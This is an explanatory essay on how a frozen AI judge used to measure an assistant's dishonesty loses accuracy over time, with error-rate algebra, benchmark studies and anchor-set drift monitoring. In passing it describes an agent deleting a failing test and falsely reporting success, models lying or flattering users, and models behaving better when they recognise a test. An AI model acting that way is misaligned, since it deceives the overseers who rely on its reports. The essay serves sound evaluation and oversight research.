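Every FutureProof value is negative, and retraining on strong answers always helped, by up to 7.6 points. (In the paper's text, that largest gain is for Mistral-24B with DPO, but in its accuracy figures it is for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe.) Each test used 2,500 pairs, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point, and the smallest differences could be due to chance.

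A negative FutureProof value doesn't prove that the training went stale. The same three models, without any training as judges, also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points when they judged strong models' answers instead of weak models' answers. Since they had no judge training that could go stale, strong models' mistakes must be harder to catch, at least for judges of this size. Ministral-8B lost more without training than with any of the three training recipes.

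RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that familiarity matters, because it compares two judges with the same base model and recipe on the same answers. Retraining mostly helped with the kind of answer the judge had trained on, as RefreshAdvantage exceeds BackCompatibility by between 2 and 9 points in all nine rows. If strong models' answers were simply better training data, the retrained judge should have improved about as much on weak answers as on strong ones.

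The paper concludes that a retrained judge can replace the old one with minimal loss on older answers. That is fair for many uses. But six of the nine retrained judges did slightly worse on the older answers, and in a series of evaluations, a loss of 2 or 3 points on those answers could be as large as the change the laboratory hopes to measure.

FutureProof can also improve when a judge gets no better at strong answers. In a further experiment with DPO, the researchers gave judges trained on weak answers one more round of training on strong ones. Ministral-8B's FutureProof value rose from −1.6 to −0.4 because the judge got worse at weak answers, while its accuracy on strong answers stayed at about 54.9%. The extra round did improve accuracy on strong answers for Llama-3.1-8B, by 3.3 points, and for Mistral-24B, by 0.7.

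New questions also lowered accuracy. Mistral-24B, trained on strong answers with the combined recipe, judged 81% of pairs correctly when it had seen the question in training (though not those answers) and 71% when it had not. A laboratory that replaces its questions, perhaps because the old ones have leaked, could lose more accuracy from the new questions than from a new generation of answers.

Losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro. The study reports accuracy there for the two Mistral judges. Their FutureProof values range from −0.1 to −1.8, and retraining gained them 1.3 to 4.4 points. MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge and less on long chains of reasoning, so a judge may become outdated at different speeds in different subjects.

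### From small judges to frontier judges

These results are a shaky basis for predicting how a frontier judge will age. The simulated timeline is short, and it mixes age with size. Ministral-8B, from the weak group, has October 2024 in its full name, and Mistral-Small-24B, from the strong group, has January 2025, so the "new" model is only three months newer but three times as large. Over several years, real models would also adopt new methods, such as extended reasoning before an answer, which neither group represents.

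The judges were also small. Before training, the two 8-billion-parameter models scored between 28% and 34% on unseen DeepScaleR questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The test included only questions that a generator had answered both correctly and incorrectly in 20 tries. This excludes questions a model always gets right, so the judges' accuracy on a model's ordinary output could be higher.

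Most laboratories would prompt a much larger model to act as the judge, without training it further. Such a judge hasn't been trained on a narrow set of answers, so it may not see the same gain from retraining. It would probably still find strong answers harder to judge, since untrained judges did too. The JudgeBench scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that a frontier judge will start out much more capable than the task requires, but it will lose that margin as the assistant's mistakes become subtler.

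### Familiar wording

A judge may also favour text that resembles what it would have written itself. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a particular model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ)]

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is low if the model could predict most of the text. A model's own writing generally has low perplexity for that model, which could explain why GPT-4 and Claude-v1 rated their own answers more highly than human raters did in experiments by Zheng and colleagues.

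If judges prefer answers with low perplexity, a fixed judge will favour answers that sound like the models of its own time. Suppose earlier versions of the assistant expressed doubt with phrases such as "I may be mistaken", while the fourth version writes "about 30% likely, because the two trials disagree". The new wording is more informative, but a judge that has rarely seen doubt expressed this way might take the 30% for false precision and flag the answer as dishonest.

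This example is a hypothesis, but there is evidence that style affects judgements other than marking maths. *Know Thy Judge* examines judges commonly used for safety evaluations and reports that changing the style of a model's output moved one measure of their performance by up to 0.24. JudgeBench and the shelf-life study largely exclude this effect because both answers in a pair come from the same model, but it could still influence a judge that compares different versions of an assistant.

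Some stylistic biases have shrunk. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's preference for it was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges, far less than researchers reported in 2023. However, they used a single rubric, and length is only one aspect of style.

### Long sessions and specialist arguments

The studies of solving and judging mostly used self-contained questions, and Lin and colleagues excluded multi-turn conversations. But an assistant that writes software may leave a log of several hundred steps. Suppose it sees a test fail at step 40, deletes the test at step 310, and reports at the end that all tests pass. Deleting a test is often legitimate, and so is reporting that all tests pass, so the judge has to connect all three distant steps to recognise the deception.

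If the log is too long for the judge's input, the evaluator has to shorten it. Cutting it into pieces may leave the failed test in one piece and the final report in another, so no single piece shows the lie. A second model could summarise the log first, but it might leave out the deletion. It would also become part of the judge, so it would have to stay frozen too. Newer assistants can work longer without help and so produce longer logs, but the fixed judge can read no more than before. The judge could therefore lose sensitivity even if the later assistant is no better at hiding what it does.

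An AI judge can also grade much shorter answers poorly if they contain specialist arguments. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model did the grading, its marks differed substantially from those of the experienced judges and chamber members on the examining committee.

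This is one exam in one legal system, and the models are no longer the latest. Experts can also disagree about legal interpretation, so some of the divergence may not be due to errors by the automatic grader. Still, a well-written legal argument can cite the right provisions and apply them wrongly, and a judge without the relevant training can assess little beyond the quality of the writing.

### Help for a weaker judge

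A judge doesn't have to be as capable as the assistant in every respect. Finding the factors of a very large number can take enormous effort, but anyone who can multiply can check them. A program that fails a well-chosen test is wrong, no matter how capable its author is. On tasks like these, an old judge could remain accurate for years.

Checking is harder when the judge has only the text. Running code can settle many questions about it, for example, but the ordinary models in CodeJudgeBench scored close to chance when choosing between two responses. An evaluator can help the judge by supplying a reference answer, though this has the difficulties described in the previous section. The evaluator can also correct the judge's scores with a small set of expert labels, but this saves less effort once the judge is no more accurate than the assistant.

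Debate is a more ambitious way to help a weaker judge. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite verdicts, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and the weaker judge decides which is right. For a proof of 200 lines, one debater might say that line 140 divides by a quantity that could be zero. The other has to answer that objection, so the judge only has to understand one line. For the long software log, a debater could quote steps 40 and 310 side by side.

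Debate depends on two assumptions. The judge must be able to recognise at least one flaw, or an answer to an alleged flaw, when somebody points it out. The debater with the true case must also have the advantage, since a judge that finds confident falsehoods persuasive could do worse with debate than without it. Both assumptions are less likely to hold as the subject becomes more specialised.

Debate also creates a problem for a fixed judge because the debaters affect the verdict, which makes them part of the judge, just as a search tool is. If the laboratory freezes the debaters, the assistant will eventually overtake them too. Using the newest model as the debater each year changes the judge, so scores from different years are no longer directly comparable.

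### Telling close models apart

A judge that makes many mistakes can still put models in the right order if they are far enough apart. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, examined how far apart they need to be. They compared the rankings from eight automatic evaluation methods, including MT-Bench, with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which, when there are no ties, is:

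τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

P is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and random ordering would give 0 on average.

One of the methods was the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference model. Its tau across all models was 0.869, which corresponds to agreement on about 93% of pairs if there are no ties. Tau was 0.730 for pairs up to 10 points apart on AlpacaEval, but only 0.196, or agreement on about 60%, for pairs within 2 points. Researchers who used the method in their papers were claiming improvements of roughly 2 points.

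Successive versions of the same assistant are likely to be close pairs. Some of the disagreement may come from the human votes, since people also struggle to tell apart models of nearly equal quality. Xu and colleagues acknowledge doubts about Chatbot Arena's reliability, and their leaderboard data stop in May 2024. But closely spaced scores are still a problem. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 had kappa scores within 13.5 points of each other. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth there and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the scores spread over 60 points.

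The fixed reference model in a system like AlpacaEval can also become outdated, even with a perfect judge. Win rates will bunch up near 100% if the reference is much weaker than the versions of the assistant being compared, and near zero if it is much stronger. Using human judges doesn't solve this. When Xu and colleagues ranked models by their win rates against a single reference using only human votes, tau with the full Chatbot Arena ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the reference. It was lowest with gpt-4-1106-preview, the reference that AlpacaEval uses.

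Using several references may help. WildBench, another of the methods, averages the results from three. Its tau for pairs within 2 points was 0.455, while the references on their own gave values between −0.43 and 0. But WildBench also makes three times as many comparisons, and much of its advantage may come from the extra data. When Xu and colleagues spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several references, the results didn't improve consistently.

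A judge can rank systems correctly and still get many individual verdicts wrong. For judges that rate search results, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends comparing their labels with human ones item by item to keep the judgements valid for future systems. The laboratory especially needs this check because it wants to know how often its assistant is dishonest, and a judge could put all four versions in the right order while getting every version's rate of dishonesty wrong.

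## Mistaking ability for values, and missing real changes in values

A judge's errors do limited harm to a long series of measurements if they are the same for every version of the assistant. If they differ between versions, the chart can show a value change that never happened or hide a real one. The laboratory sees only the share of answers the judge flags, so it needs to know what determines that share.

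### What the flagged rate contains

Let p be the true share of dishonest answers, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge correctly flags a share Se of the dishonest answers, which contributes p·Se. It wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the honest answers, which contributes (1 − p)(1 − Sp). The flagged rate q is the sum of the two:

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Now compare an earlier version of the assistant (1) with a later one (2). If only the true rate changes, from p₁ to p₂, the flagged rate changes by (Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1)(p₂ − p₁). Holding the true rate at p₂ and moving the judge to its new error rates adds the rest:

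q₂ − q₁ = (Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1)(p₂ − p₁) + p₂(Se₂ − Se₁) − (1 − p₂)(Sp₂ − Sp₁)

The term with p₂ − p₁ is the real change, shrunk by the judge's imperfection. Its multiplier, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags honest and dishonest answers equally often. The term with Se₂ − Se₁ is the effect of the change in sensitivity, which matters only for dishonest answers and so has the weight p₂. The term with Sp₂ − Sp₁ is the effect of the change in specificity, which matters only for honest answers and so has the weight 1 − p₂. It has a minus sign because a more specific judge raises fewer flags.

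When the behaviour is rare, losing specificity changes the flagged rate much more than losing the same amount of sensitivity. If 10% of answers are dishonest, losing one point of specificity adds 0.9 points to the flagged rate, while losing one point of sensitivity removes only 0.1. The rate will therefore jump visibly if the judge starts to flag true statements about recent events, but may barely change if it starts to miss subtle lies.

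### A false rise and a hidden one

Suppose 10% of the first version's answers are dishonest, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The judge then flags 135 of every 1,000 answers (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135).

In one hypothetical case, the next version is exactly as honest but mentions more events after the judge's knowledge cutoff, so the judge's specificity falls to 0.88. Nothing else changes. The flagged rate becomes 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.12 = 0.198. The laboratory sees 63 more flags per 1,000 answers, all on honest answers.

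In another case, the next version takes on harder problems and misleads users more often, in ways the judge can't follow. The true rate of dishonest answers rises to 0.16 while sensitivity falls to 0.55, so the flagged rate is 0.16 × 0.55 + 0.84 × 0.05 = 0.130. The rise in dishonesty adds 5.1 points to the flagged rate and the lost sensitivity removes 5.6, so the chart shows a slight improvement. But the judge now misses 72 dishonest answers per 1,000 answers, up from 10.

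The same arithmetic can show how much a judge's error rates would have to differ between two models to produce a published result even if the models behaved the same. OpenAI's deception monitor flagged 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking, and OpenAI put its sensitivity at 84%. Suppose the two models were equally deceptive and the monitor raised no false alarms. Its sensitivity on gpt-5-thinking would have to be about 37% to produce the whole drop, and even lower if it raised false alarms at the same rate on both models. A difference in false alarm rates could produce the drop more easily. If the monitor wrongly flagged 3% of honest responses from o3 but only 0.24% of those from gpt-5-thinking, both models could have been deceptive in 2.2% of responses. These error rates are hypothetical, but labelling a modest number of responses from each model would show whether they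 are close to the real ones.

### Correcting for known error rates

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it the same way and notes that it fails when Se + Sp = 1, because the denominator is then zero. For the first version of the assistant, the estimator gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.10, which is right. The table shows its estimates for the later versions.

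| | First version | Specificity falls | Dishonesty rises, sensitivity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Flagged rate | 0.135 | 0.198 | 0.130 |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 0.10 | 0.174 | 0.094 |
| Corrected with the new error rates | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The correction is exact with up-to-date error rates. With the old rates, it exaggerates the false rise. The "corrected" rate rises by 7.4 points, compared with 6.3 for the flagged rate, because the formula divides the whole change by 0.85, including the part that comes from the judge's new mistakes. In the other case, the correction with the old rates still shows a small fall.

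According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the correction remains unbiased when the true rate differs between the labelled answers and the answers under test, as long as the judge's error rates on honest and on dishonest answers are the same in both sets. The correction therefore works when a model's values change, which is what the laboratory is looking for, but not when the judge becomes obsolete. Epidemiologists have the same problem. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of pandemic surveillance, describes the estimator as unbiased "under constant test characteristics".

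*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a case where a shared correction went wrong. Mistral Large judged biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its J was 0.382 on Qwen's answers but only 0.094 on Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates in the same formula removed the confident mistake but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, because the judge was too weak on Gemma's answers for the correction to be useful. The judge was assessing correctness, but the same algebra applies to verdicts on dishonesty.

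A weaker judge also increases the random error in the corrected rate. With 1,000 answers, the flagged rates in the worked cases have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The correction divides this by J, which gives 1.3 points at the original J of 0.85 and 2.1 points at the J of 0.50 in the case with lost sensitivity. These figures don't include uncertainty about the error rates themselves. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a judge of AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. No correction can recover the true rate from zero flags, and the paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of how common the failures are.

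A judge's error rates can also change without the judge getting worse at any particular kind of answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge is rarely equally reliable on everything. Suppose the laboratory's judge has a specificity of 0.97 on answers about settled matters and 0.77 on answers about recent events. Its overall specificity is 0.95 if recent events make up 10% of the honest answers but 0.88 if they make up 45%, and that drop is enough to produce the false rise in the worked case.

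Shen and colleagues deal with uneven reliability by grouping answers according to how confident the judge is. They estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates within each group, then average the results, weighted by group size. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative they tried. A laboratory could group answers by whether they depend on recent events. The old error rates might then remain usable within each group, though someone would still have to check this.

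### Greater accuracy read as greater honesty

A correction can only recover the rate of whatever the reference labels count. If every false statement is labeled dishonest, an assistant that learns more facts will look more honest, even to a perfect judge.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how closely safety benchmarks follow general ability. They combined a dozen capability benchmarks into one ability score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighting that best separated the models. They calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with safety scored so that higher is better.

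| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Bias, where the text supplies the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias, where the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
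| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.67. TruthfulQA, often used in research on truthfulness and deception, therefore correlates with ability more strongly than a typical ability test does. More capable models were also more sycophantic. A laboratory that tracked only TruthfulQA could report steady improvement in truthfulness while its assistant became more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

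A high correlation with ability doesn't prove that a benchmark measures only ability, since developers with the money to train larger models may also do more safety training. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to follow ability while tests of behaviour tend not to, but they warn against assuming this of a new benchmark without measuring it. Even the two halves of BBQ, a single test of bias, have opposite relationships with ability. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may be different today.

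A better definition of dishonesty removes much of the confusion. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts a lie when a model contradicts its own belief, whether or not that belief is true. In each of the 1,500 examples, a prompt gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, perhaps in a press statement. The model also answers neutral questions about the same fact three times, plus two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If these answers are inconsistent, the model has no settled belief, so it cannot have lied.

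In MASK, the judge reads each reply and records which answer, if any, the model has committed itself to, and a program compares the records to determine whether the model lied. Asking a judge directly whether the model's statement matched its belief had proved unreliable. This design should also help a judge that has fallen behind the models it evaluates. The assistant that correctly tells a tenant that an email is enough would say the same when asked neutrally, so it would not count as lying. The judge needs to understand the assistant's claim but doesn't need to know German tenancy law to record it.

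In MASK, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty across 27 models. An evaluator who used accuracy to measure honesty would have got the direction of the trend wrong. But the negative correlation should be read cautiously, because ability also affects how often a model can lie. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest lying rate in the full results, 13.1%, but it was explicitly honest only 13.9% of the time. In the remaining cases it evaded, refused or had no consistent belief. The negative correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues excluded the cases without a consistent belief, and disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. The evidence that larger models were no more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were less honest.

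MASK still relies on its judge to recognise evasions. Manual labels matched the automated pipeline's final verdict in 86.4% of 150 examples drawn from all the models. The main evaluation covered 30 models, so this check had about five examples per model, too few to tell whether the judge classified the newest models' answers as accurately as those of older models.

### Partial answers where the judge expects a refusal

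A model's way of refusing can change too. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training between o3 and GPT-5. OpenAI trained o3 to decide whether to comply or refuse, but trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as it could within the safety rules. GPT-5's reward was its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, so an unsafe answer got no reward however helpful it was, and a safe but useless refusal got little.

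One example is a request for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. o3 supplied the calculations when the request read like an engineering exercise, but gave a one-line refusal when the wording hinted at harm. GPT-5 declined to give the figures even in the innocent-looking version, but it pointed to the fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

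A judge whose rubric dates from when models refused in one line could make two kinds of error here. It might flag this reply as compliance because it spends several paragraphs on firing systems, which would lower the judge's specificity. Or it might pass a similar answer because it opens with an apology, even though later paragraphs give away too much, which would lower its sensitivity. Both are inferences, since Yuan and colleagues did not try an older judge on GPT-5's answers. The problem is likely to spread, because a growing body of research, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) notes, trains models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

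OpenAI changed its standard for refusals along with the model. Its earlier policy required models to refuse requests that came too close to asking for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, refusal depends on whether the answer would materially help someone cause harm, and a broad overview of how car thieves work is allowed. If a judge with the old rubric flags such an overview, it is following its instructions correctly.

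GPT-5's willingness to give partial help is a real value change under the definition used here, since the model now favours a different response to the same request. But it would be a mistake to read this as a greater willingness to do harm. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of GPT-5's answers to prompts about illicit behaviour as safe, compared with 85% of o3's. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful. On prompts related to biological risk, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of them as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models, but GPT-5 did better in both the human and automatic evaluations.

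An evaluator could have the judge record whether the model refused, whether it gave material help with wrongdoing, and how serious that help was. A single yes-or-no verdict would lose most of this information. With separate records, the evaluator could distinguish a falling refusal rate from a rise in harmful help.

### Models that recognise a test

The judge can be right about every answer and the chart can still mislead if the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test. Let r be the share of test questions that the assistant recognises as a test, a its rate of dishonesty when it does, and b its rate when it does not. The true rate in the test is:

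p(test) = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Suppose a version of an assistant lies in 4% of its answers when it recognises a test and in 12% when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of the questions, it will lie in 10.4% of its test answers. A later version with the same two tendencies that recognises 70% of the questions will lie in 6.4%. The laboratory would see measured dishonesty fall by more than a third because the assistant had become better at spotting tests, even though its behaviour with ordinary users might not have changed.

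The evidence that models recognise tests is stronger than the evidence that this recognition changes their behaviour. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe at its best layer separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also reports that test recognition appears to increase with model size, so r may well rise from one version to the next.

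However, a model that recognises a test does not always act differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and finds that detection and behaviour can diverge substantially, so an evaluator has to measure both. In the formula, if a and b are equal, recognition does not distort the score, even when r is high.

Models probably recognize a fixed set of questions as a test more easily over time, because later versions may have seen the questions in training. A laboratory could run EvalDetectBench on its own 1,000 questions with each new version to estimate how easily the model identifies them as a test. Careful writing also helps, and Ren and colleagues kept placeholder names such as "ABC Company" out of MASK because such names make a prompt look like a test.

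### Controls that separate ability from values

One control is to compare versions only on tasks that both can do. Before testing whether the assistant lies about a fact, the evaluator asks neutral questions to check that both versions know it, much as Ren and colleagues excluded cases where the model held no belief. For refusals, the evaluator could first confirm that each version can complete a harmless task of the same difficulty. The remaining tasks will be easier on average, which should also help the judge. But the comparison leaves out anything only the newer version can do, including new kinds of deception.

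Another approach is to change the style of answers while keeping their content the same, since style can sway a judge. The laboratory could take the first version's answers, which already have reference labels, and have a model rewrite them in the style of the fourth version without changing what they claim. If the judge flags 12% of the honest originals and 20% of the rewritten ones, the change in style has lowered its specificity by eight percentage points. Someone has to check the rewritten answers, because dropping one "probably" can turn an honest answer into an overconfident one.

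Testing whether the judge would detect a real value change is harder. The laboratory can create such a change by training two copies of the same model that differ only in a small, known way. Suppose experts confirm that one copy's rate of dishonest answers is 5 percentage points higher than the other's. If the judge's error rates are the same for both copies, the rate at which it flags answers should be 5 × (Se + Sp − 1) points higher for the more dishonest copy. That is 4.25 points for the original judge in the worked cases, but only 2.5 once its sensitivity has dropped to 0.55. With 1,000 answers from each copy, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the laboratory could easily miss the smaller difference.

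Yuan and colleagues trained a pair of models that comes close to this. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data and other post-training, but one was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. Human reviewers rated the two about equally safe (0.87 and 0.90) but found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Running an old judge on both would show directly whether it mistakes partial help for harm.

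A system prompt is an easier way to create a change. Telling models to be honest raised MASK honesty scores by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 points for Llama-2-13B. The evaluator knows which direction the score should move, though not by how much. Deliberately induced dishonesty may also be cruder than the kind that emerges in training, so a judge could detect the first and still miss the second.

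Successive checkpoints of one model give a more natural comparison. *Value Drifts* (2025) follows a model's stances on topics such as immigration through post-training. For each topic, it averages the probability of a stance over many questions and subtracts the earlier checkpoint's average from the later one's. It draws its questions from a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries and filters out purely factual ones, such as a question about the current immigration rate. Without the filter, a model that had only learned newer statistics might appear to have changed its stance.

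Studies that compare whole generations of models are harder to interpret. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values expressed by GPT, Qwen and Llama models have become more concentrated with each generation, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. The models' values may have become more settled, but GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions and often went off topic, so its scattered answers may reflect a lack of ability.

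A direct test would have one frozen judge score the values of several model generations, with new reference labels for each. Yuan and colleagues come closest, reporting both automatic and human ratings of o3 and GPT-5. But their reviewers applied their own idea of safety while the automatic grader applied OpenAI's policy, and matching averages can still hide different error rates. The argument that a fixed judge will misread value changes therefore rests on the algebra and on experiments about correctness and quality.

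### When ability and values can't be separated

A sceptic might object that these controls are meant to separate values from the abilities they depend on. An assistant can't be honest about its uncertainty unless it can tell how reliable it is, and it can't avoid a subtle harm it doesn't understand. *Safetywashing* itself describes safety and general capability as "intertwined", because a more capable system causes fewer accidents but can do more damage if someone misuses it.

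A better measure can sometimes separate ability from values. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the outcomes, so scores could improve for years just because models know more answers. Another, the root-mean-square calibration error, compares the model's confidence with its success rate at that level of confidence, so a model that knows little can do well by being appropriately unsure. In *Safetywashing*, the correlation with accuracy across language models was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for the calibration error.

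Two traits can also correlate across models but fail to change together within a matched pair, as happened when Yuan and colleagues changed only the safety training. Some evidence also suggests that the behaviour reflects an underlying tendency. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes, some honest and some dishonest, and the models that preferred the honest ones lied less on MASK.

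The objection is strongest when a new ability creates a new choice. The first version of the assistant could not work on software for three hours, so it never had the chance to delete a failing test and keep quiet about it. If the fourth version does this in 3% of its sessions, the laboratory has no earlier rate to compare that with and should not record a rise from zero. It can report the 3% as the start of a new series and keep the old series for the choices that every version has faced.

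## Checking whether a fixed judge still works

The easiest way to check a judge is to have it score old answers again. An anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs with fixed reference labels, which the judge scores repeatedly so that an evaluator can detect changes in the judge. The laboratory can use the 1,000 expert-labelled answers from the first version of its assistant. Apart from randomness in sampling, an unchanged judge will give those answers the same verdicts three years later, even if it misses every lie in the current assistant's answers.

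To learn about the current assistant, the laboratory needs a fresh audit sample of its outputs with new reference labels. If the anchor scores are steady but the judge makes more mistakes on the fresh answers, the judge is becoming obsolete. If the anchor scores have moved, something in the judge has changed, and the laboratory has to find out what before it draws conclusions about the assistant or decides whether the judge is obsolete.

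Anchors are worth running even on a judge that nobody meant to change, because an update to the software that serves it or a bug in the code that extracts its scores can change the scores without changing the weights. Scoring the anchor set several times at the start shows how much the results vary by chance.

### Detecting a change in the judge

Li built an anchor set into a system that continuously monitors an AI product. A cheap judge scores every interaction, a stronger judge scores a sample, and the monitor raises an alarm when quality appears to fall. If a provider's update makes the stronger judge stricter, the monitor will show a drop in quality even though only the judge has changed.

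Li's remedy is to mix old answers with human labels into the strong judge's work. In the main configuration there are 200 anchors, and the judge re-scores a randomly chosen one at every fifth item. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the method records the gap between the judge's score y and the human label h, rescaled to stay between 0 and 1:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

The judge's scores don't have to match the human scores. If the judge has always scored a little higher than the humans, the average gap at the start, g₀, already includes that difference, and only a departure from g₀ counts as evidence that the judge has changed.

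An imaginary bet determines how large a departure has to be. The method starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter, multiplying the stake after each re-score by:

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. If the judge has not changed, g averages g₀ and the bet is fair. A gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and makes only fair bets, without going into debt, has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the game lasts. If the judge has become stricter, g tends to fall below g₀ and the stake grows. A second bet tests whether the judge has become more lenient. Li's first dataset has five qualities to score, so there are ten bets, two for each. An alarm sounds when any stake reaches 100. Each bet has at most a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, so the total chance is at most 10%.

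The system now has a quality alarm and an anchor alarm. A stricter judge can set off both, and the quality alarm may sound first, so Li's attribution rule includes a guard window of W items after the quality alarm. If the anchor alarm sounds before the quality alarm or within the guard window, the rule attributes the change to the judge. If the quality alarm sounds and no anchor alarm has sounded by the end of the window, the rule attributes the change to the product. In one run, the judge changed at item 300, the anchor alarm sounded at item 735 and the quality alarm at item 1,098, so the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge.

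Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items from HelpSteer2, a dataset of assistant answers with human ratings. One test replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash to imitate a silent version update. The new judge was slightly more lenient, raising the average score for any quality by at most 0.07. The anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 runs. A later comparison in the paper, which appears to exclude alarms raised before the change, gives 97%. With only 50 anchors and a quarter as many re-scores, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. On a dataset of summaries, the full anchor set detected the same update in 50 of 60 runs. The rule never attributed the change to the product in these tests, but this was partly guaranteed because only falling scores trigger the quality alarm, and a more lenient judge raises scores.

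A stricter prompt made for a harder test. It told the original judge to choose the lower mark when torn between two, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 and could set off the quality alarm. With a guard window of 50 items, the rule correctly blamed the judge in 91 of 120 runs. With a window of 300, it did so in 110. The summaries lost more marks under the strict prompt, so the anchors reacted faster and the rule was right in all 120 runs. (Li's text gives 240 of 240, but the table lists 120.)

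The product had also got worse in half of these runs. Li still counts blaming the judge as correct in those cases, because the judge's scores no longer support a conclusion about the product. An evaluator who gets this verdict still has to check the product by other means. The anchors are pooled across topics, so they are less likely to catch a judge that has changed on only one topic, such as code.

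### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Li compares the bets with a z-test on a rolling window of recent gaps, rerun after every new gap, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. At the 5% level, this test raised a false alarm on 75% of HelpSteer2 streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% of the summary streams.

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Someone who keeps testing and stops at the first alarm risks a false alarm with each test. If the laboratory tests its anchors at twelve releases, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Li's streams produced about 240 re-scores each. Neighbouring tests used mostly the same data, so the risk grew more slowly than this formula implies, but still grew.

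A laboratory that plans twelve checks can divide the 5% among them and test at about 0.4% each time. Li's bets suit monitoring with no planned end, because the 10% limit covers the whole run however often the laboratory checks. They also missed less than the other controlled method in the comparison, the Page–Hinkley test. That test, a standard way of detecting a shift in an average, caught the lenient update in only 8% of the HelpSteer2 runs.

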